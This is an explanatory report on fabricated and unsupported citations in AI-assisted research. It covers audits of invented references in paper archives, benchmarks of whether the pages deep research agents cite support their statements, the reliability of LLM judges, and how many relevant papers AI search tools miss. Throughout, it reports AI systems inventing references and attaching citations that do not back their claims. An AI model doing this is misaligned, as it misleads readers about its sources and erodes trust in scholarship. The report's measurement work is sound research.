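Two large audits appeared in May 2026. In one, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. Their data stop in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued to December.

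The main difficulty in such an audit is avoiding false alarms, because a real reference can be missing from every index. Zhao's team first searched for each title in a combined copy of two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, and a further search with cleaned-up titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Google Scholar resolved some of the rest.

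Some references had always failed to match, and their share was steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues took that share as the normal rate of error and counted only the excess over it, rather than judging the remaining references one by one. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN.

The excess might include some real works, if authors have begun to cite more obscure material for other reasons. But Zhao and colleagues found a larger excess in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, which supports their explanation. Most affected papers had a few bad references among many good ones. Their authors tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last-named author had 62.1% fewer earlier papers than the last-named author on similar unaffected papers.

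Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, also led the other audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter. It is best known for finding a twelvefold rise in fabricated references. Tay gives the rates as about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first weeks of 2026. Some papers contain several fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

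The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers.

HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) describes an audit in which a program checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main biomedical index. This excluded 23% of references. If the record didn't match the reference as printed, the program searched for the title elsewhere. The audit could catch an invented title attached to another paper's number, but not an invented title with no number.

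To reduce false alarms, the team had a language model separate fabricated references from harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles, and independent reviewers checked the results. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the system was 91% accurate. As Practical Neurology points out, the check estimated precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the system missed.

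Topaz also said that review articles do worse than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6. These figures are probably counts of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which come to 11.4 per 10,000 overall in the audit. The interview presents them as counts of fabricated references, but the audit's totals come to 16.4 references per 10,000 papers, so nearly all the papers would have to be reviews. Reviews also have longer reference lists, which may explain part of the gap.

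The two audits give very different rates for the same archive, PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. Topaz's team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year. Topaz's Lancet figure is probably a minimum, because its method leaves out so much.

Neither audit can show how often a tool fabricates references. As a made-up example, suppose a fifth of all references come from AI. If the tool fabricates 10% of those and authors catch 95% of the fabrications, 0.1% of published references will be fabricated. A tool that fabricates only 1%, with authors who catch half, produces the same 0.1%. The published share can also rise while the tools improve, because more people use them. Topaz's team also couldn't establish what caused any given fabrication, and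 lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes alongside careless use of AI.

### What checkers, journals and preprint servers do

Several free programs now look up every reference in a paper. Badalova and Mayr (2026, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems ranging from wrong authors to works that nobody could trace. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 of the bad ones.

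The test covered only three documents, so the rates are rough, but false alarms at anything like this level would overwhelm an editor. At arXiv's rate, 1,000 references would include about four fabrications, and a program with RefChecker's false-alarm rate in this test would flag around 500 sound references along with them. Flagged references still need to be checked manually. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checking confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 suspicious references.

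Some citations are wrongly flagged as nonexistent because a database request fails. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models on orthodontic questions, counting failed requests as proof that a citation doesn't exist raised the measured hallucination rate from 74.2% to 89.8%.

Publishers and conferences have begun to act on invented citations. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers. Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references, according to Tay. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars whose names had appeared on invented works, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

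arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output in a paper, including fabricated references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's paper before arXiv will take it. There was plenty for the policy to catch. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated citations submitted to arXiv had been getting past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Peer review did no better: of the fabricated citations in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% were still there in the published version.

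### What an existence check misses

A reference listed in Google Scholar may still not exist, because Scholar creates entries for some works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations there. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the original mistake may have been human. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper, it said that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it.

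Zhao's audit has the same weakness. It counts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference is more likely to pass the more often authors copy it.

A working identifier doesn't guarantee that a source is genuine either. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that researchers found 1,655 records by non-existent authors on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives its records genuine DOIs, the permanent codes that many checkers rely on. If an academic tool indexed such records, it could cite them with details that match the record exactly. Even when a paper is real and every detail of the citation is right, looking it up can't show whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

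## Do the cited sources support what the report says?

Finding a misattributed claim requires comparing the source with the sentence that cites it. Several teams have done this for large numbers of citations, usually with an LLM judge instead of a human reader. The share of sound citations ranged from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. Much of this range comes from differences in the scoring rules, though the tools also differed.

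### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) report some of the bleakest results in *Cited but Not Verified*. The team, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 language models a web search tool and had them write reports with citations. The questions came from a pool of 130, taken from DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks, and BrowseComp, a set of hard puzzles with short answers. An ordinary program then split the reports into sentences and matched each sentence with the pages cited for it.

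Each pair of sentence and page then went through three checks. The link check tested whether the page opened. For the topic check, an LLM judge decided whether the page was about the same subject as the sentence. For the support check, a judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page and gave a pass or a fail. These are eight of the 14 models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
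|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google passed the link check at least 94% of the time and the topic check at least 80% of the time, but the support check only 39% to 77% of the time. In 100 citations from GPT-5.4, a reader would have found 100 working pages, about 94 on the right subject, and only 48 that supported the sentence citing them. Glancing at a page is therefore a poor way to tell whether it supports the sentence.

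Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Onweller and colleagues think that citing more makes a model less accurate because it has more passages to mix up. GPT-5 Mini fits this explanation, as it had the most cited statements (1,272) and the lowest support score of the 11 models.

The support scores may be less precise than they look, because they may be based on only 30 questions per model. The paper also gives the share of questions for which each model produced a properly cited report, and those shares do seem to be based on 30 questions, since all of them are multiples of one thirtieth. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's 83.3% is 25 out of 30, whereas no whole number out of 130 gives 83.3%.

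### What happened when the models searched more

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of times two of the models could use the search tool, then ran the support check on the resulting reports.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
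| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The link and topic scores stayed above 92% at every depth. The paper's summary gives the average fall in support as approximately 42%. That figure is in percentage points, and is the average of GPT-5.4's 62-point loss and Claude Opus 4.6's 22-point loss. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude lost 28%, or 53% on average.

The proposed explanation is information overload: the models keep finding relevant pages but lose track of which page contained which fact.

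The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each score, but we can guess it from the percentages. At ten calls, Claude passed 92.3% of link checks and 74.4% of support checks, which would be 36 and 29 out of 39. At two calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be as few as 4 out of 5. With 11 out of 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%, so the scores at two calls may be unreliable.

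GPT-5.4's scores at 30 and 50 calls are consistent with larger samples, of about 135 and 142 citations. Its 47.7% in the main comparison is also higher than its score at any depth beyond two calls, which suggests that the two experiments differed in some other way, perhaps in their questions. Both models' scores fell at nearly every step, so the direction of the trend is more convincing than the size of the fall.

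### What the support check counted as a failure

The support scores would probably be higher under more lenient rules. A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence or didn't mention the fact, or if the judge was unsure. The rule is sensible for readers who want to verify a claim, because a page can't confirm a fact it never mentions. But GPT-5.4's score of 48% doesn't imply that the other 52% of its statements were false.

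The results also depend on how much of each page the judge read. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the topic check. They don't mention a cut for the support check, but in their outline of the program both checks receive the same page text. If the support judge also saw only 800 words, it would have failed any claim whose evidence was in a table further down. This could explain much of the gap in the results, since the opening of a page usually shows its subject but not its detailed findings.

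The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences. Suppose a paragraph on heat pumps has one sentence each on how they work, a subsidy, a common complaint and sales, with a citation only after the last. If the source covers only sales, the last sentence passes and the other three fail, although many readers would take the citation to apply only to the last. Hirsch and colleagues, who traced errors through multi-agent systems, also told their annotators to look for a sentence's citation in the surrounding text, so the rule isn't odd. But it penalises models that write long paragraphs with few citations.

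It is also uncertain how accurate the judge is. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but didn't publish how often the reviewers agreed with it.

One rule favoured the models by letting a page pass if it was merely consistent with the sentence. Overall, though, 39% to 77% probably underestimates how often a cited page supports the claim that a reader would connect with it. The rules are less likely to explain the fall with search depth, because they were the same at every depth. They could explain it only if deeper searches also changed the reports, for example by leading the models to longer documents or longer uncited passages.

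### Why other benchmarks give different numbers

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher scores for 16 systems tested in April and May 2025. The four deep research agents scored between 78% and 90% for citation accuracy. Of the 12 assistants with web search, ten scored between 74% and 94%, and the other two, both Perplexity models, scored 39% and 49%.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first extracted each statement for which the report cited a page, merging statements that repeated the same fact from the same page. It then read the page's text and checked whether it supported the statement. The final score is the average of each report's percentage of supported statements, so a report with five citations counts as much as one with a hundred. A report with no citations scores zero.

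Onweller's questions came partly from this benchmark, so the questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Checking only statements that clearly have a citation is more lenient than applying a citation to earlier statements in a passage, which probably explains much of the gap. The models and judges also differed, and neither team scored the other's reports.

A long report can contain many citation errors even when a high percentage of its citations are accurate. Gemini's agent had about 111 supported citations per report at 81% accuracy, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. Perplexity's agent had 31 supported citations per report at 90% accuracy, which implies three or four unsupported ones.

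Harder tasks lower the scores even when the scoring method stays the same. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the electronics company Oppo applied Du's scoring to 100 tasks that required hard evidence and strict methods. Of the 13 systems tested, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy, at 66%, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*.

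In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested nine search assistants and agents on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. More than half were loaded questions about public controversies, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The researchers used a language model to compare every statement in an answer with every source the tool listed, about 80,000 comparisons. From these they measured citation accuracy (the share of citations whose source supports the statement) and the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.

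A tool's citation accuracy can differ widely from the share of its statements that the sources support. Citation accuracy ignores claims that have no citation, so a tool can score well by citing only its safest statements. You.com's agent had a citation accuracy of 72.3%, yet 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. GPT-5 with deep research had a citation accuracy of 79.1%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support.

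Some of the DeepTRACE numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, but 97.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported. Both figures can be correct only if nearly all its accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software couldn't read. The general finding that many statements lack support deserves more weight than any single score.

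Perplexity published its own benchmark, *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. It contains 100 tasks taken from real requests to Perplexity's agent, and experts wrote a marking scheme for each, with an average of 39 points. About five of those points concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the primary documents that the experts expected. The LLM judge sees the report and one point at a time, but not the cited pages, so a citation score shows whether a report refers to the right kind of source but not whether the source supports the claim.

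Perplexity's agent came first in the company's own test. The design was only partly in its favour, since the experts had to revise any marking scheme on which Perplexity scored above 90%. But the competing Claude models ran without a research mode and were told to end with an "exact answer" and a confidence level, a format that suits puzzles better than reports.

Du's and Zhong's benchmarks put three companies' agents in the same order, but Venkit's puts OpenAI's first. Each agent's score also varies by more than 30 points between benchmarks:

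| Benchmark | Perplexity | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, April–May 2025 | 90.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | 58.0% | 79.1% | 50.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues, February 2026 | 64.6% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The versions changed between tests, so some of the differences may be real. OpenAI's agent, for example, ran on GPT-5 in August 2025, but Zhong's team tested an o3 version.

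A stricter rule about uncited claims can bring a score close to zero. *DREAM* (2026) scores Smolagents, an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, at 4.78 out of 100 for citation integrity because it rarely cited sources for its claims. The same agent had the highest factuality score of the three agents in that comparison, 58.15.

### How reliable are the judges?

Du and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 pairs of statement and page. The judge matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Correcting for errors of that size would only move OpenAI's score from 78% to about 80%. Venkit's team did a similar comparison on 100 checks and found a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match.

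Other researchers use kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), kappa between GPT-4o mini and the majority view of three people ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across five kinds of judgement about citations. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for Chinese legal reports.

Agreement is lower on difficult cases. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight judges on a set of citations deliberately built so that few (18.4%) supported their claims. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa on support, 0.70, but the differences between the judges were within the margin of error, so a more expensive judge brought no measurable gain in accuracy on support.

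Many of the disagreements arise because some judges are stricter than others. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, out of a sample of 102, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Two human annotators also disagreed on some claims, matching on only 87.8% of the 49 they both labelled. GPT-5.2 was the harshest judge in DRACO too, giving the top system 50.4 out of 100, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 70.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5.

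All three judges ranked the same four systems at the top, but OpenAI's o3 agent scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini was the judge and lower with the other two. Scores from different judges aren't directly comparable, and even the ranking is reliable only where the gaps between systems are wide.

A vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that averaging judges with arbitrary thresholds still provides no standard of truth, and that only verified answers can. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three people did about how comprehensive an analysis was, yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Comprehensiveness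 is harder to define than whether a source supports a single claim, so this is close to a worst case.

### Models released since mid-2026

The models in these benchmarks date from 2025 and early 2026, and there is less evidence on later ones. The best comes from *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), which required models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. By the strictest count, 97.9% of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims had a quotation that appeared in the source. The figure was 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash's 612 claims, but only 34.4% for the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

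That is a large improvement, but a genuine quotation can still come from the wrong study or support only half of the sentence that cites it. GPT-5.4 passed the same test on 98.3% of its claims, but fewer than half its citations passed Onweller's support check.

Citations often support a claim only partly. In *OpenBioRQ* (June 2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's citations fully supported the claim, 45.8% partly supported it, and 13.1% pointed to the wrong paper. A benchmark with only "pass" and "fail" could report either 41% or 87% support, depending on whether it counted partial support as a pass. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the partial verdicts might become full support if they read the whole paper.

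Scoring is becoming more careful. The November instructions to the judge in *CompareDR* (2026) let it decide that a source only partly supports a claim, or that there isn't enough material to tell, and a page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. The judge also assesses whether the cited source supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. But as of August, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark checked every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

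### What it costs the reader to check

Checking a report with 60 cited claims takes three hours if it takes three minutes to open each source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. In Zhong's tests, Perplexity's agent took about four minutes to write a report and OpenAI's o3 agent took about 30.

Some claims take longer than three minutes to check. If 15% of pages are unreadable, as in Venkit's study, the reader can't check nine of the 60 without finding another copy. Some tools highlight the relevant passage, which should save time. But Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026) found in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* that the highlighted text in tools for questioning documents often didn't match the answer, so the researcher had to search anyway.

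A conclusion drawn from several papers takes even longer to check. *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, describes a test by the medical librarian Amy Bergeron. She asked Consensus what outcomes follow when surgeons use pedicled flaps, one kind of tissue flap, to rebuild the mouth after cancer treatment. In Quick mode, Consensus answered that these flaps lead to more complications than free flaps, another kind. In Pro mode, it gave the opposite answer. Each answer was supposedly based on 10 papers. Finding out which was right requires reading the papers, not just looking up one passage. When the article's author repeated the question, the contradiction was gone.

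Most readers will check a sample instead. Twenty random checks take an hour. If a quarter of all citations are wrong, the chance that 20 checks find no error is about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). If 5% are wrong, it is about 36% (0.95²⁰). These figures treat each check as independent. For a single report with exactly 60 claims, the chances are slightly lower, at about 0.1% if 15 claims are wrong and 29% if 3 are wrong.

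An hour of checking will therefore almost certainly expose a bad report, but it can't confirm that a report is good. If six of the 60 claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would still miss all six about 8% of the time. If three were wrong, the reader would have to check 38 claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, which takes nearly two hours. A reader who finds one error still won't know where the others are.

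A reader with an hour may do better to check the claims that would change their decision, starting with exact figures. One system in Oppo's tests gave an investment fund's return as 30.2% a year over 20 years, although such data isn't public. But a targeted check doesn't show how accurate the rest of the report is, because the reader chose the claims that seemed most important or suspicious.

An LLM judge can also reduce the number of claims a reader has to check. Suppose that 15 of the 60 claims are wrong and the judge is as accurate as the one Du and colleagues used. It would flag about 14 of the wrong claims and two correct ones, so the reader could check all 16 in 48 minutes and miss only one error. On harder material, a judge might miss a quarter of the errors, or about four, and the reader would have little reason to check the claims it had approved.

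## What do the tools miss, and can they tell what matters?

Omissions are the hardest errors to count because someone has to already know all the relevant papers, and for most subjects nobody does. The few good measurements come from small literatures that people had already searched thoroughly by hand.

The number of results from an older search engine helps the user judge whether a search is too broad or too narrow. If a library database returns 123,452 results, the search is too broad, and if it returns five, the search is probably too narrow. Many AI search tools show only the 10 to 100 results they rank highest, as Tay (2026) explains in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* Semantic search doesn't separate matches from non-matches, so it has no total to report. Some tools now display a second, larger number. In one of Tay's searches, the digital library JSTOR showed 52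 results selected from 10,526. He thinks the larger number is most likely the pool of candidates the program considered, which would make it of little use for estimating how many relevant papers the user is missing.

### A literature of 102 articles

The Spanish plume is a flow of warm, dry air that often accompanies severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In 2025 the meteorologist David Schultz and two co-authors published a review of how scientists have used the term. They searched four sources for the exact phrase and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles published between 1968 and 2023. Of these, 84 mention the plume only in passing. Of the 18 that discuss it substantially, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument and four are specifically about it.

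Schultz then helped turn this collection into a test. In November 2026, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues reported in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* how AI tools performed on four parts of a literature review: finding the articles, interpreting them, synthesising them and proposing further research.

For the first part, the team used five tools to search for articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", without giving them the 2025 review. The searches ran in late July and early August 2026 on each provider's entry-level paid plan, which limits how much a deep research agent can search in one run.

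| Tool | Model | Plan | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT Plus | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT Plus | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google AI Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Pro | 15 |
| Claude's Research mode | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Pro | 7 |

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its browser. Together, the five tools found 57 articles and missed the other 45. Gemini may have found more than it was counted as finding, because it reported 35 suitable articles but named only 16. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspired new research, measures the papers an agent sees during its search separately from those in its final ranking, which are the only ones that matter to the reader.

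These results exaggerate the loss in one respect, because most of the 102 articles barely discuss the plume and someone who wants to understand it can do without them. At least one tool found three of the four articles that are specifically about the plume. But the individual tools found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles, so even the most successful missed a third of them.

Earlier chatbots did worse on a similar exercise. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024), Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli gave three of them the inclusion criteria of 11 published reviews on a shoulder injury. GPT-3.5 found 13 of 109 articles, GPT-4 found 15, and Google's Bard found none.

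OpenAI and Anthropic now have newer models than the ones in the plume study. *ScholarCatalyst* tests Claude Fable 5.1, and Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, mentions a physicist's work with GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might plan its searches better, but it would still need access to the articles.

### Four barriers

Al Kalbani's team tested the effect of access by running Codex and Claude Code twice each with the same prompt. They cleared the browser's cookies before the first run, and Al Kalbani signed in to the University of Manchester's library before the second. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Each tool ran only once under each condition, so some of the difference could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain Claude Code's fivefold increase.

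**Subscriptions** account for much of what the tools miss. The publisher Wiley hosts 62 of the 102 articles. Signing in raised Codex's count there from 21 to 53 and Claude Code's from 12 to 53. The agents also couldn't use Web of Science, a large index of journal articles, without the university's subscription.

Some websites also **block bots**, even from articles that are free to read. The American Meteorological Society opens its articles to everyone after a year, but its website refused Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before signing in. The site let in Codex, which found eight. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents, and gave Codex a test meant to keep out bots. Signing in got the agents past some of these blocks as well as the paywalls, so the experiment can't separate the effect of blocking from the effect of paywalls.

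Searches of **metadata-only indexes** miss articles, even for people who pay. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches the full text, returned 183.

**Scanned pages** can't be searched for a phrase, and Wiley supplies articles from before about 2005 in the journal *Weather* as images. The five tools found 2 of the 11 pre-2005 articles in *Weather*, but 7 of the 11 pre-2005 articles in other journals. The only article specifically about the plume that none of the tools found was by Gray and Marshall, published in *Weather* in 1998.

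This test covered only general-purpose tools. Specialised academic tools avoid some of the blocks because they have their own indexes, but those indexes have gaps too. Many of these tools draw on the same open collections, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and most search only metadata, according to Stockholm University's library guide *Searching with AI*. The University of Tübingen's *AI Research Tool Overview* adds that most of the collections consist mainly of English-language journal articles with a DOI, and cover books and work in other languages poorly. Tübingen's librarians therefore expect the tools to work better for medicine and the natural sciences than for the humanities.

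Publishers can offer more full text, but their coverage is still incomplete. Elsevier's research assistant, LeapSpace, has the full text of 42% of research articles published since 2021, by the company's own count in *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI* (2026). Those articles receive 56% of recent citations, so the collection leans towards work that other researchers use. For most recent articles, LeapSpace has at most an abstract.

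### Old classics, recent papers and a gap between

Poe and Dryer argued in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2026 that AI-written reviews have a "missing middle". They said the reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers since 2023, but little in between, because the tools can't get past paywalls.

The plume results support part of this by showing a tilt towards recent work. At least one tool found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onwards (78%), but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). The tools found two of the four older articles, but four are too few to show whether the tools favour old classics. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes the same tilt towards recent work and attributes it to the tools' reliance on papers they can open online, which tends to exclude books, chapters and older articles.

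Paywalls can't be the whole explanation. After signing in, Codex found about the same share of articles from before 2000 (72%) as from 2020 onwards (74%). Claude Code, with the same access, found 39% of the older group and 93% of the newer one. In a later part of the study, the team gave the tools all 102 articles as files, and Google's NotebookLM still cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between.

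### When the missing papers would change the answer

René Bekkers, a sociologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who studies charitable giving, tested whether AI tools could find replications, which repeat earlier studies to see whether the results hold. Replications are important to find but easy to overlook. He had a list of 48 in his field and asked the tools to find them. He posted the results in October 2026 and updated them in November.

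Torres summarises the results for fifteen tools, which together found half of the replications. Google Scholar Labs did best and found about a third, while most of the others, including Perplexity, found fewer than ten. Up to 70% of LeapSpace's results were false positives. Longer prompts with explanations and examples didn't improve recall.

Google Scholar Labs may be ahead because of its index. Tay notes in *Scholar Labs Early Review* that the deep research agents from Google and OpenAI did not use that index. The plume study also suggests that the index matters, since Google Scholar, which covers full text, found far more articles than Web of Science did.

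Missing a replication is worse than missing an average paper. Bekkers also led a review of research on giving, which Lake (2026) describes in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. Fewer than 1% of the publications were replications, and only about 60% of those reached the same conclusion as the original study. For example, the claim that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous did not reliably replicate. A tool that found the original studies but missed the replications would present the effect as real, even though its citations were genuine and accurate.

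### Doubts about the answer key

Larger benchmarks usually treat a published paper's reference list as what a search should have found. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models, giving seven deep research agents only the topic of each survey. The best, OpenAI's o3 agent, found 20.9% of the papers the surveys cited, or about 11 of the 53 in an average survey. Four of the others found less than 7%. In a repeat of the test with three newer agents, the best result was 25.1%, mainly because the agents listed more papers.

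Much of the research on language models is free to read on arXiv, so paywalls probably explain little of this shortfall. But two experts who each wrote a survey on the same topic wouldn't choose the same 53 papers either, and the agents' figures would look better if somebody had measured how much the experts' choices overlap, for comparison.

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, built a program that reads a whole computer science paper, searches for related work, and follows the references in the papers it finds, then the references in those references. On 250 papers, the program recovered more than 80% of the references, compared with less than 20% for an ordinary keyword search.

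The program reached 80% of the references with a list of about 10,000 papers. The average paper had about 37 references that counted, so roughly 30 of the 10,000 would be ones it had cited. The best version of the program had 52% of the references in its top 1,000 papers, 22% in its top 100 and 10% in its top 20. Following references therefore solves much of the problem of finding papers, but not the problem of choosing among them. The program also started from a finished paper, which someone new to a subject doesn't have.

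Sahu and colleagues then asked whether the authors' reference lists were a good standard for judging the program. An LLM judge rated only 51% of the authors' references at least moderately relevant to the paper that cited them, compared with 86% to 88% for lists of the same length from the best versions of the program. Authors cite standard methods, software and famous older papers that have little to do with their topic. Their lists were also about 2.5 times as likely as the program's to cite the authors themselves or a direct co-author.

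So some of what the tools "miss" in such tests doesn't matter to the reader. But the judge saw only the title and abstract of each cited paper, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones. It also rated relevance to a topic, and a highly relevant paper can still add nothing.

### Estimating what is missing from overlap

A user without a full list of the relevant papers might try to estimate how many a search missed by comparing it with a second search. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. In theory, the same calculation works for papers, where those found by both searches are the equivalent of the marked fish.

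For example, if two tools each find 40 papers and 30 papers are on both lists, the second tool found 75% of the first tool's papers. If it also found 75% of the whole literature, the total is about 53 papers (40 / 0.75). The two lists contain 50 different papers, so only about three seem to be missing.

The calculation assumes that the papers on one list are no easier for the other tool to find than the rest. Suppose the literature contains 100 papers, 47 of which neither tool can open. Each tool finds 40 of the other 53, and the lists share 30. The estimate is still 53, because it covers only the papers the tools can open. The two lists together contain 50 papers, so the user believes she has 94% of the literature when she has 50%.

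The more two tools agree, the stronger the false impression that their results are complete. If both search the same index and return the same 40 papers, the estimated total is 40, so no papers appear to be missing.

In the plume study, the overlap method would have estimated a total of at most 67 articles, when the true total was 102. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two lists must share at least 25 articles (42 + 40 − 57), which gives the maximum estimate of 67 (42 × 40 / 25).

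Scoring tools against their pooled results has the same flaw. A 2024 study by Jain and others, cited by Al Kalbani and colleagues, scored five language models against the combined references of all five. By that method, Codex's recall on plume articles would have been 74% (42 of 57), when its real recall was 41%.

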